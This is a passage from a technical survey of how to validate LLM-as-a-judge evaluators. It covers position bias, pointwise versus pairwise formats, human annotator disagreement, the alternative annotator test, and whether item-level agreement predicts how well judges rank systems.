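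Neither accuracy nor kappa can identify this problem. On JudgeBench, Qwen 3 8B had an accuracy of 64.5% and a flip rate of 36.7%. If it called no ties, each flipped pair was right in one order and wrong in the other. Its accuracy on the stable pairs was then about

(0.645 − 0.367/2) / (1 − 0.367) = 0.73.

A paper that counts only the verdicts that stay the same after the swap would therefore report about 73% for the same judge, on 63% of the pairs. Both figures are useful, but readers need to know which one the paper gives.

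The average flip rate was 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench, the harder benchmark. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% to 38.0%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, so a stronger judge may not flip more often on harder benchmarks. The check needs no human labels. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) uses it to give each judge a score that captures both position bias and random changes of verdict.

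### Who picks the pairs

Pairwise accuracy depends on which pairs the researcher chooses, as GPT-4's results on MT-Bench showed. In the example with six responses, the human scores differ by at least two points in eight pairs and by one point in six. If the judge's ties count as half right, its accuracy is 94% on the pairs that differ by at least two points and 75% on those that differ by one.

Suppose a judge's score is the true quality of a response plus random noise with a standard deviation of one point. If two responses differ by d points, the judge puts them in the right order with probability Φ(d / √2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

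| Difference in quality (points) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the same judge | 64% | 76% | 92% | 98% |

Pointwise correlations and weighted kappas have a similar weakness, since they rise when the sample covers a wider range of quality. But a team can get a representative range by scoring a random sample of its outputs, whereas the difficulty of pairs depends on how the team chooses which responses to compare.

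The accuracy of real judges varies about this much between data sets. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 score responses from 1 to 5 and converted the scores into preferences. Their average accuracy was 90.5% on ordinary instruction-following pairs from a test set called LLMBar and 71.5% on InstruSum, a set of summaries. Some of the difference may come from noisier human labels rather than harder pairs.

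### The same judges in both formats

To find out whether side-by-side comparison changes a judge's opinion, researchers have to run the same judge on the same responses in both formats. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, did this with pairs that already had human preferences. In the pointwise format, the judge scored each response separately, and the higher score won. These are the percentages of correct verdicts:

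| Test set | Format | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-Adversarial (319 pairs) | Pointwise | **52** | **83** | **78** | **88** |
| | Pairwise | 36 | 78 | 68 | 86 |
| MT-Bench (1,131 judgments) | Pointwise | 52 | 55 | 62 | 52 |
| | Pairwise | **61** | **68** | **67** | **69** |
| RewardBench, chat (358 pairs) | Pointwise | 76 | 89 | 92 | 90 |
| | Pairwise | **88** | **96** | **96** | **94** |

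(The higher value is in bold. A fifth judge, Llama 3.1 8B, is missing because Jeong and colleagues print two different pairwise results for it on LLMBar-Adversarial, 48.6% and 61.4%.)

Each pair in LLMBar-Adversarial contains one response that follows the instruction and another that looks better but doesn't follow it. One prompt asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. People preferred a response about a single robotic vacuum cleaner, but when GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the two responses, it chose a long list of applications because it was more comprehensive. When GPT-3.5 Turbo assessed the list without the other response, it flagged that the prompt had asked for only one example.

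Jeong and colleagues read the judge's reasoning for 100 wrong pairwise verdicts. In 64 cases, the reasoning correctly described what was wrong with the worse response, but the verdict still favored that response.

Pairwise judging did better on the two ordinary test sets. Some of its lead on MT-Bench probably comes from ties, because the pointwise judge used whole-number scores and gave many responses the same one. On RewardBench the researchers removed most ties by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. Pairwise judging still led by 4 to 12 points, so ties can't explain the whole advantage.

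The disadvantage on misleading pairs may be smaller for strong judges. It was 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 2 points (6 of the 319 pairs) for GPT-4o. All of these models are old by now.

### Style and forced choices

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether style affects one format more than the other. They used two small and two large open models from the Llama and Qwen families as judges. For each MT-Bench pair, they recorded which response the judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing the facts. The judges switched their preference to the rewritten response in about 35% of pairwise cases and 9% of pointwise cases.

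These percentages aren't error rates, because MT-Bench has no objectively correct answer and some people may also prefer the more assertive version. A low flip rate can even indicate a poor judge, since a judge that gave every response a 5 would have a flip rate of zero.

Tripathi and colleagues partly answered this objection with a second experiment. They wrote 400 prompts, each with three formatting rules that a program could check, and then made the rule-breaking responses sound more assertive. Pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially when a response broke only one or two rules, while pointwise accuracy hardly changed. At least on these prompts, the pointwise judges were responding to the rules and not just ignoring all differences between responses.

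The judges also saw pairs in which both responses obeyed all the rules and only the style differed. The two scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases. In the pairwise format, the same judges called a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although the prompt offered that option. (Tripathi and colleagues describe their scores as weighted averages, which would almost never be exactly equal, so the tie rates presumably refer to rounded scores.)

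A pairwise judge may pick a winner when neither response is better. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a similar result for two OpenAI judges, which answered each of 29 questions 50 times in both the pointwise and pairwise formats. They often chose a winner even when their own average scores for the two responses barely differed.

Responses with equal scores can still differ in quality. Landesberg compared both formats on 7,000 pairs, with GPT-5 as the judge. Even on a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5 gave both responses the same score in 59.8% of the pairs. It agreed with the reference preference on 75.2% of the rest. If the ties were settled by coin flip, agreement across all pairs would be about 60%. When GPT-5 compared the responses directly, it almost always picked a side, and Landesberg found that its choices reflected real differences between responses that had tied.

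The two results are compatible. Tripathi and colleagues built pairs that did not differ in the quality under test, so any verdict other than a tie had to come from something else, such as style. Landesberg used pairs whose reference scores usually differed, so a tie often discarded information. To find out which case applies, a team can take the pairs that the judge scores as ties and check whether its pairwise verdicts on them agree with people more than half the time.

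### When scores contradict choices

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, measured how often a judge's scores disagree with its own pairwise choices. They used responses to 580 questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user queries. They had the judge score each response from 1 to 5 and compare pairs in both orders, and they recorded a tie if the two verdicts differed. The scores and choices conflicted in 23% of pairs for Llama 3.1 70B, 28% for GPT-4o and 37% for the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

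Wang and colleagues describe these conflicts as cases in which a lower-rated response beats a higher-rated one, but their formula also counts every pair that ties in one format and not in the other. If a judge gives two good responses a 4 and then prefers one of them in a direct comparison, that counts as a conflict, although the two verdicts are easy to reconcile. The share of outright reversals must be lower than the reported share of conflicts, but the published figures don't show it separately.

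When the researchers used a finer, 100-point scale and averaged the scores, weighted by their probabilities, the conflict rate fell from 23% to 15% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 28% to 23% for GPT-4o. This fits the view that coarse scores cause many of the conflicts.

A 100-point scale provides far fewer than 100 usable levels. In *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), three judges scored 15,406 responses in five formats. A scale from 0 to 100 carried as much information as 7 to 12 equally used levels, two or three times as much as a scale from 1 to 5. With a yes-or-no verdict, at least two responses tied for the top score in 77% to 78% of prompts, so a team choosing the best response would usually have to pick at random among the tied responses.

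The choice of statistic can change which format looks best. The yes-or-no format ranked first of the five by Kendall's τ-b, which discounts ties, but last by both τ-a, which counts tied pairs in its denominator, and the rate of agreement on the top response. A team that uses scores to select responses should therefore not choose a format by τ-b.

Gondara and colleagues also used each format to select training data for 66 models. Models trained on the selected data beat models trained on random data, but the researchers couldn't detect any difference between the formats. This may mean that the choice of format matters little for training data, or that the differences were too small for the experiment to detect. The researchers also used AI judges, not people, to evaluate the trained models.

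### The case for each format

Supporters of pairwise judging can point to its better results on ordinary responses. A comparison can reveal small differences that a scale would round away, and it doesn't require a definition of a "4". Pairwise judging is the natural choice when the only question is which of two similar models gives better answers.

Pointwise judging requires fewer calls to the judge. Scoring six responses takes six calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 30. Scores also show whether a response is acceptable, which a comparison can't do if both responses are bad. A safety team that needs a violation rate therefore has to grade responses one at a time. The evidence on style suggests that the team should also use scores when some models may have learned to sound better than they are, particularly if the judge is weak.

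Unlike scores, which always produce a consistent ranking, pairwise verdicts can conflict, because a judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Wang and colleagues found at least one inconsistency in 15% of groups of five responses for Llama 3.1 70B and 24% for GPT-4o. Most of these involved ties, where the judge called A equal to B and B equal to C but not A equal to C. That needn't be a mistake, since two small differences can add up to a noticeable one. Adding the judge's probabilities for each verdict over both orders of the responses reduced the rates to 4% and 6%.

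A team can combine the two formats. Jeong and colleagues had the judge write about each response separately before comparing the two. On LLMBar-Adversarial, this raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's pairwise accuracy from 36% to 54% and GPT-4o-mini's from 68% to 78%. On MT-Bench, it made little difference for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o but lowered the accuracy of GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini by about 3 points each.

### Which figures can be compared

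A fair test of the two formats needs the same judge, pairs, human labels and rule for ties. Jeong and colleagues come close to this on RewardBench, and Landesberg's test also uses identical pairs. Even then, the human labels can favour one format. Tripathi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's ratings and rankings implied different preferences. People produced the MT-Bench labels by comparing two responses, so a pairwise judge has the advantage of doing the same task.

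Most other comparisons between published figures aren't valid. The 35% and 9% from Tripathi and colleagues are changes from each format's own starting point, so they can't be subtracted from an accuracy. The 23% to 37% from Wang and colleagues comes from comparing judges with themselves, without human preferences. In *Rating Roulette*, judges agreed with themselves more when labelling single summaries than when comparing chatbot answers, but the material differed as well as the format.

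Two pairwise accuracies are comparable only if they come from the same pairs, or from pairs of similar difficulty, and are computed with the same rule for ties. A pointwise kappa is not comparable with a pairwise kappa unless the prevalence is known. The judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity, whose kappa was 0.14 at a prevalence of 1%, would reach 0.80 on randomly ordered pairs of one positive and one negative response, with ties broken by a coin flip.

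## When people disagree about the right label

Every statistic so far, pointwise or pairwise, needs a reference label, which researchers usually get by majority vote. Votes of 5 to 0 and 3 to 2 then produce the same label, so the statistic penalizes a judge that agrees with the two dissenters as much as one that disagrees with all five annotators.

Critics of this practice argue that on subjective questions the judge should match the split itself. If two in five people find a joke offensive, "not offensive" poorly describes how people see it. Defenders reply that much disagreement comes from careless annotators or vague instructions, so a more precise rubric, or experts discussing the hard cases, can produce a label worth matching. The dispute also affects what it means for a judge to be "as good as a person", because that comparison usually relies on how often people agree with each other.

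### Human agreement as a ceiling

A judge's agreement with the reference label can be higher than the agreement between two people, as the example of three voters from Zheng and colleagues showed. This is easier when the reference label is a majority vote, because the vote removes some of the individual errors.

Suppose each item has a right answer, "yes" or "no", and each person independently gets it right 80% of the time. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of cases. The majority of three people is right with probability

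0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

A judge that is also right 80% of the time, with independent errors, matches this majority in 74% of cases (0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104).

| Share of matches with | One person | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge as accurate as one person | 68% | 74% | 77% |
| A judge that is always right | 80% | 90% | 94% |

The judge in the first row is no better than a person, but its 74% agreement with the majority of three looks better than the 68% agreement between two people. Even a judge that is right only 73% of the time would match the majority as often as two people match each other. A fair test measures how often the judge and a fourth person each match the same majority, which must exclude the fourth person's vote. A person whose vote counts towards the majority of three would match it 84% of the time in this example.

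Disagreement between people also limits how well a judge's scores can correlate with theirs. If two people's scores correlate at 0.50 because each person adds independent noise to the true quality, a perfect judge's scores correlate at √0.50, or 0.71, with one person's scores and at 0.87 with the average of three people's scores.

The calculation assumes that each item has a right answer and that people's errors are independent. If something misleads them all in the same way, the majority label will be wrong, and a judge that gives the right label will be scored as wrong.

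### Splitting items by how much people agree

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, show how a single figure can make a judge look like a substitute for people. They used data sets with several human labels per item and calculated agreement separately for items on which people agreed and items on which they didn't. One of the data sets, MNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Five people labelled each item, and the judge was Claude 3 Sonnet, whose verdict was the majority of 20 runs. These are the values of Krippendorff's alpha:

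| Items | Share of items | Between people | Judge and human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Over all items, the judge seems to agree with the majority slightly better than people agree with each other. But its agreement falls well short of theirs on the items where people are unanimous, where its errors are hardest to excuse. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that noisy labels make the judge appear to approximate the majority.

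Suppose two people label each item "yes" or "no" and disagree on 60% of the items. They agree with each other 40% of the time, while a coin flip matches either of them 50% of the time on average. The coin looks better than a person only because it always matches one of the two people when they disagree.

However, the split exaggerates the judge's shortfall because it selects items by the human labels. The agreement of 1.00 between people follows from the definition of the split, and a sixth person would not have reached it either. When four of five people agree, 6 of the 10 pairs of labels match, which gives an alpha of about 0.40 regardless of who the people are.

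The published shares allow a fairer comparison. If we set aside one of the five people at random, the other four agree on every unanimous item (58% of all items) and on a fifth of the items with one dissenter (another 5%), because one time in five the dissenter is the person set aside. When the other four agree, the fifth person therefore agrees with them 92% of the time (58/63). The judge matched the majority on 89% of the unanimous items and 78% of those with one dissenter, so it would agree with the four about 88% of the time on the same selection of items.

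On MNLI, the judge is therefore about 4 points behind a person, and not 11 points as the comparison with unanimous people suggests. On SNLI, a similar data set, the same calculation gives 91% for the person and 80% for the judge, so the gap there is real and large. (Elangovan and colleagues did not tune their prompts, and the models are old by now, so neither gap indicates how current judges would do.)

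Summaries scored from 1 to 5 show the same effect of selection. For relevance, Mistral Large had an alpha of 0.38 with the median human score, close to the alpha of 0.40 between people. The alpha between people was 1.00 on the items where all three agreed and −0.09 on the items with the least agreement. The judge's alpha changed much less, from 0.43 to 0.32, so nearly all of the change in the gap came from sorting the items by human agreement.

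Disagreement can also change which judge looks best. On that last group of summaries, Mistral had a higher Spearman correlation with the median human score than Claude 3 Sonnet did (0.42 versus 0.36), but with a single annotator as the reference, Claude was slightly ahead (0.22 versus 0.19).

### Why alpha may not suit machines

Krippendorff designed alpha to check whether human coders are reliable. He said it measures reliability only if the coders work independently from the same instructions, they are interchangeable, and nobody knows the correct answers. Elangovan and colleagues argue that a judge isn't interchangeable with the people who define the right answer.

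They also argue that people and AI judges make different kinds of errors. A person who slips will often answer differently the next time, which lowers agreement between people. A judge that misunderstands a kind of item may repeat the mistake every time. On MNLI, Claude had an alpha of 0.96 between runs, even with random sampling turned on.

However, *Rating Roulette* found that the judges it tested were inconsistent with themselves on several tasks, so some of a judge's errors can be random too.

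Alpha can still be useful for comparing a judge with people, but because of this objection, a high value doesn't establish that the judge is reliable in Krippendorff's sense.

### Comparing distributions

For matters of taste, Elangovan and colleagues propose comparing the spread of the judge's ratings with the spread of people's. Their statistic, binned Jensen–Shannon divergence, works like this:

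1. Group the items by their median human score, or by the most frequent human choice if the labels have no order.
2. In each group, calculate the share of human ratings at each level (P) and the same for the judge's ratings (M). Let Q be the average of the two distributions.
3. Calculate the divergence ½ Σ P log₂(P/Q) + ½ Σ M log₂(M/Q). This is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.
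4. Average the divergences over the groups, weighted by the number of items in each.

Suppose ten responses have a median human score of 3, and their 30 human ratings are 20% twos, 60% threes and 20% fours. A judge that gives all ten responses a 3 has a divergence of 0.24. A judge that gives two of them a 2, six a 3 and two a 4 has a divergence of 0, no matter which responses get which score.

The second judge therefore ranks higher, although it matches the median on only six of the ten responses and the first judge matches it on all ten. This ranking is right if the judge is meant to simulate how an audience would react, but wrong if it is meant to give each response the best single score. Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge that the statistic can hide errors on individual items, so they recommend using it to supplement the usual measures and also splitting results by how much people agree.

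They also recommend plotting both distributions for each group. For the coherence of summaries, the plot shows that Mistral never gave a 1 and rarely gave a 5, while the median human score was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries. Mistral's alpha of 0.49 does not reveal this difference.

Comparing distributions instead of agreement with the majority can change which judge looks better. In 38 MT-Bench comparisons between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, people preferred GPT-4 in 53% of cases. As a judge, GPT-4 preferred its own answers in 74%, while Claude preferred GPT-4's in 45%. Claude was closer to the human win rate and had the lower divergence from human judgments (0.13 versus 0.18), but GPT-4 agreed with the human majority more often on individual comparisons (61% versus 50%). With so few comparisons, this is only an illustration.

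### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that, unlike these measures, gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a judge can replace a human annotator. The test checks whether the judge represents a group of annotators at least as well as one of their own members does. It requires at least three annotators and 50 to 100 randomly sampled items.

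For categories, the test has five steps:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the annotator left out.
2. Calculate how often the judge's share is at least as high as the annotator's (ρ_judge), and how often the annotator's is at least as high as the judge's (ρ_annotator). Ties count for both.
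3. Choose a cost allowance ε, to reflect that people are slower and more expensive. Test whether ρ_judge is significantly greater than ρ_annotator − ε. If so, the judge beats this annotator.
4. Repeat for every annotator, and correct for having run several tests.
5. Calculate the winning rate, the share of annotators the judge beats. If it is at least 0.5, the judge passes.

For numerical scores, the test uses the typical distance from the other annotators' scores instead of the share of matching labels.

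In this invented example, three annotators and a judge label 100 responses "yes" or "no":

| Human labels | Items | Judge sides with the majority | Judge sides against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 72 | 65 | 7 |
| Only annotator 1 differs | 15 | 13 | 2 |
| Only annotator 2 differs | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Only annotator 3 differs | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Leaving out annotator 1 means comparing both annotator 1 and the judge with the other two annotators. On the 7 items where the judge contradicts all three people, annotator 1 matches the other two and the judge matches neither, so annotator 1 does better. On the 13 items where annotator 1 is alone and the judge agrees with the other two, the judge does better. They tie on the other 80. The judge is therefore at least as good as annotator 1 on 93% of the items, and annotator 1 is at least as good as the judge on 87%.

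To test the difference, score each item 1 if the annotator wins, −1 if the judge wins and 0 for a tie. With d̄ as the average of these scores, s as their standard deviation and n as the number of items,

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n).

For annotator 1 and an ε of 0.10, this is (−0.06 − 0.10) / (0.445 / 10), or −3.59.

| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ_judge | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
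| ρ_annotator | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| t | −3.59 | −2.83 | −1.44 |
| p-value | 0.0003 | 0.003 | 0.08 |
| Judge wins | Yes | Yes | No |

Calderon and colleagues recommend the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false wins to 5%. With three annotators, it compares the p-values, from smallest to largest, with 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The judge beats two of the three annotators, so it passes with a winning rate of 0.67.

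The outcome depends heavily on ε. The judge beats no annotators at an ε of 0, one at 0.05, two at 0.10 and all three at 0.15. A team should therefore fix ε before seeing the results. The number of items also matters. With the same proportions in a sample of 50, the judge would beat only one annotator at an ε of 0.10 and would fail.

Calderon and colleagues compare judges by the average of ρ_judge over the annotators, which is 0.93 here, because the winning rate depends on ε and ignores the size of each win. They tried six models on ten data sets. Closed models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did better than open ones and passed on eight of the data sets. Adding examples to the prompt helped on most of the data sets, but asking the model to reason step by step did not bring a similar improvement.

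The test is fairer than comparing the judge with a majority vote and people with each other, because it scores the judge and the annotator against the same reference, which excludes the annotator's own vote. But with three annotators and two labels, siding with a lone dissenter never counts against the judge, because the judge then ties with all three annotators.

The cost allowance can also let a useless judge pass when one label is rare. Suppose three annotators all flag the same 5 of 100 responses, and each also flags 3 that nobody else does. A judge that never flags anything loses to each annotator on 5 items and wins on 3. With an ε of 0.10, t is −2.82 for all three comparisons, so the judge passes with a winning rate of 1. A team looking for rare violations should use the modified version that Calderon and colleagues offer for unbalanced labels.

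### When more than one answer is defensible

The alternative annotator test allows annotators to disagree, but it assumes that each annotator has one answer per item. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) consider items for which a single annotator finds two answers reasonable. Most validation sets require annotators to choose one answer, and people and LLM judges can choose differently even when they find the same answers reasonable.

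In this invented example, people consider 20 of 100 responses clearly toxic and 50 clearly harmless. They would accept either label for the other 30, but choose harmless if they have to pick one. Judge M gives the same answers as people, except that it labels the 30 doubtful responses toxic when it has to pick one. Judge N never accepts both labels. It labels all 30 doubtful responses harmless, along with 5 of the clearly toxic ones.

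| | Judge M | Judge N |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on forced choices | 70% | 95% |
| Responses it considers possibly toxic (people: 50) | 50 | 15 |
| Agreement on which responses are possibly toxic | 100% | 65% |

A team that wants to filter out everything a reasonable person could call toxic should use M and prompt it to list every label that could reasonably apply. If the team chose by forced-choice agreement, raw or corrected for chance, it would pick N instead.

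Guerdan and colleagues measured this effect using 9 commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, which covered qualities such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. In the worst case they found, the judge that scored best on the usual forced-choice statistics performed 31% worse than the judge picked by their own method.

The preprint *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with eight models. The researchers asked each model for a single answer and for a "response set" of every answer it considered reasonable, repeating each request 10 times per item. They then used the response sets to decide which outputs to suppress and to estimate how common a property is. For each agreement statistic, they selected the judge with the best score and calculated how much worse it performed on these tasks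 than the best available judge.

The existing data had no response sets from people, so Guerdan and colleagues modeled them using a parameter β, the probability that someone who chose the negative label would also accept the positive one. At a β of 0.3, for example, 30% of the people who called a summary inconsistent with its source would also have accepted "consistent". The judges' estimated β varied widely even on a single task, from 0.10 to 0.53 for the fluency of summaries. The researchers varied the human β over the range they had found for the judges.

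Raw agreement, the kappas and alpha led to worse choices of judge even when β was small. Statistics that compare the full distribution of forced choices did better. The best of these was the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human distribution to the judge's, Σ P log(P/M), which is large when a judge almost never gives an answer that many people give. It performed almost as well as the researchers' preferred statistic until β reached 0.2 or 0.3. The divergence in the other direction, Σ M log(M/P), was less reliable. On the fluency task it ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which increased the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries by 28 percentage points.

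They recommend the mean squared error between response sets. For each item, one list gives the probability that a person's response set contains each label, and a second list gives the same for the judge. The error is the squared difference between the two lists, summed over the labels and averaged over the items. In the toxicity example, M's error is 0. N differs from people on one label for each of the 30 doubtful responses and on both labels for each of the 5 it missed, so its error is (30 × 1 + 5 × 2) / 100, or 0.40.

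A team with existing forced-choice data doesn't have to start again. In the experiments, asking people for both a forced choice and a response set on 100 items was enough to estimate how they convert response sets into single choices. Choosing judges by the resulting error worked almost as well as choosing them with complete information.

The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. The researchers defined success by response sets, so a statistic calculated on response sets was bound to do well, and the human response sets came from a model that used the same β for every item in a task. The experiments show that forced choices can mislead badly if people resolve doubts this way, but they can't show how often people do. Response sets matter only if the team will act on them. If a filter has to follow the single label that most people would choose, N is the better judge in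 the example after all.

### When a single label is enough

Despite the evidence against majority labels, there may still be a better way to produce a single label, and Guerdan and colleagues recommend this where possible. If the instructions include a "maybe" option and tell annotators to use it whenever both answers are reasonable, a single choice carries the same information as a response set. An ordinary agreement statistic then works, with three labels instead of two.

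A more precise rubric can also settle which label is right. Suppose annotators disagree about whether a response that quotes a slur to condemn it is toxic. A company can add a rule for this case, and the judge should then follow the rule even if most annotators would have voted the other way. But if the question is which of two poems readers prefer, a rule would replace the readers' taste with the taste of whoever wrote the rule.

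Expert adjudication has a similar limit. Experts can correct a misread document or a missed calculation, but if they agree only because one of them gave way, the final label hides a disagreement that will return when other people use the system. Calderon and colleagues describe expert consensus and extensive quality control as the usual ways to establish true labels, and they designed their test for teams without the resources for them.

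A team can often tell careless errors from real differences of opinion by having the same annotators relabel some items without seeing their first answers. Careless errors tend to change between rounds, while differences of opinion tend to persist. If annotators still disagree after the team has clarified the instructions, any single label will misrepresent some of their views.

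## Which statistic predicts success in which use

The most direct way to test an agreement statistic is to select judges with it and measure how well they perform in their intended use. Few researchers have done this. The result also depends on the use, because errors that make a judge unsuitable for one use can be harmless in another.

### Why some errors cancel in a ranking

Suppose model X gives the better response on 60% of prompts and model Y on the other 40%. One judge is right 70% of the time, whichever model is better. It prefers X on 54% of prompts (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). Another judge is always right when Y is better but only 80% of the time when X is. Its accuracy is 88%, yet it prefers X on only 48% of prompts (0.6 × 0.8).

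| Prompts | Chance that the 70% judge ranks X first | Chance that the 88% judge ranks X first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 10% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

Adding prompts corrects the less accurate judge's result but makes the more accurate judge's wrong result look more certain. Raw agreement and kappa are both higher for the 88% judge because they count errors without recording which model benefits.

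*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* has data on both levels because its five judges and the human voters compared the same responses. For 23 pairs of systems, the voters' favourite had a win rate of at least 60%. The study drew random samples of 25, 50 and 100 contests for each pair, and called a sample size sufficient if at least 95% of the samples of that size pointed to the voters' favourite.

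| Source of verdicts | Kappa with voters | τ of ranking | Pairs where 25 contests were enough | Pairs where no tested size was enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 14 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 14 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 3 | 16 |
| Human votes | – | – | 15 | 0 |

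Haiku's kappa is "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale, but the ranking it produced was one of the two closest to the voters'. The kappas are low partly because the study left out human ties, so every tie from a judge counts as an error. If the voters chose each position equally often, Haiku agreed with them on about 69% of the contests in which it picked a winner.

Even so, kappa put the five judges in the same order as τ did, apart from the ties in τ. A judge with a low kappa could still rank well, but judges with higher kappas ranked at least as well. Five judges are too few to show that this holds generally. Luna also ran with its reasoning turned off, and the reference for each contest was a single visitor's preference, so the table doesn't show which judge is most often correct.

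### How far the two levels diverge

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested many more judges, 48 in total. Eight were reward models, and the other 40 came from prompting ten language models in four ways: to give a score from 0 to 100, to choose one of five grades from "very bad" to "very good", to say whether the response was good (using the probability of "yes" as the score), and to compare the response with one from an older GPT-4. Each judge graded the responses of 63 systems to 500 difficult prompts. The paper compared the resulting rankings with the one from votes on Chatbot Arena.

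The best judge, Qwen2.5 72B with the five grades, reached a τ of 0.83, so it reversed about 8.5% of the pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model reached 0.82, the same as GPT-4o. These figures are slightly high because each comes from the prompt and method of combining scores that gave that model its highest τ. The prompting method mattered nearly as much as the choice of language model. Asking for a score or a grade generally worked better than asking for a comparison with GPT-4's response, except with GPT-4o.

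Judges with higher accuracy on RewardBench did not always rank systems better. Gera and colleagues acknowledge two other possible reasons for this. Their comparison prompt differed from RewardBench's, and developers may have tuned some reward models to do well on that benchmark.

They also measured two traits that item-level statistics don't capture. One is bias towards particular systems, and they measured this by how unevenly a judge's win rates departed from the human ones. Most judges strongly favoured the model Athene-70B, and many ranked it first. These judges ranked an older GPT-4 too low. It was 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38 among the judges.

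The other trait is decisiveness. When people preferred the stronger system 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B often preferred it more than 90% of the time. This exaggerates the gap between the systems but can help with ranking, because it takes fewer responses to show which system is ahead.

Across the judges, τ correlated with decisiveness at 0.55 and with bias at −0.56, and the two traits were almost unrelated. Together they would account for about 58% of the variation in τ. Some of the correlation with bias was inevitable, because the researchers measured bias against the same human votes that produced the reference ranking. Those votes also came from different prompts than the judges saw, so some of the apparent bias could be due to the difference in prompts.

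### What search engines taught earlier

Researchers who evaluate search engines faced this problem long before AI judges existed. They have people label whether each document is relevant to a query, then use the labels to score search systems. If two people disagree about many documents, the scores might seem worthless.

Voorhees tested this in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (1998) by having different people label the same documents. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) puts the overlap between her assessors at 0.36. Overlap is the number of documents that the assessors agree are relevant, divided by the number that any of them calls relevant. Yet the τ between system rankings based on different assessors' labels was 0.89.

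Parry and colleagues repeated the experiment on a 2019 data set from TREC, a series of search contests run by the US standards institute NIST. For each query, two of eight search researchers relabelled a sample of the passages. The queries were short, with no description of what the searcher wanted, and the overlap was only 0.15. But τ was 0.90, almost the same as in the older study.

A few systems did fall sharply under the new labels, often ones that used a commercial language model or had learned from one. Parry and colleagues suspect that developers had gradually fitted their systems to the original assessors' opinions. The researchers also scored the new annotators as if the annotators were search systems. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the annotators scored about 0.81 and the best systems 0.78 to 0.80, so a higher score on this data set may only mean a closer fit to one set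 of labels.

Studies of AI judges in search therefore often report agreement on both individual labels and system rankings. *Judging the Judges: A Collection of LLM-Generated Relevance Judgements* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025) presents 42 sets of AI labels from the LLMJudge contest. Each set covers 4,423 pairs of queries and passages, graded on a four-point scale. The organizers calculated kappa and alpha on the labels, and τ on the rankings of search systems. Many of the sets ranked the systems consistently, even though some had much higher grades than others.

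*Best in Tau@LLMJudge* (2024) describes the entry with the highest τ in this contest. The entry graded each passage on four criteria with separate prompts, then combined the grades. Other entries agreed better with the human labels but had noticeably lower τ. With 42 entries and only 25 test queries, luck may have helped decide the winner, but the contest is still evidence that the best judge by kappa can differ from the best judge by τ.

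### Errors among the best systems

*Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) suggests a minimum τ of 0.9 for replacing human labels with AI ones, which is close to the agreement between different human assessors' rankings. But τ weights easy and hard pairs equally, and most pairs in a large contest are easy.

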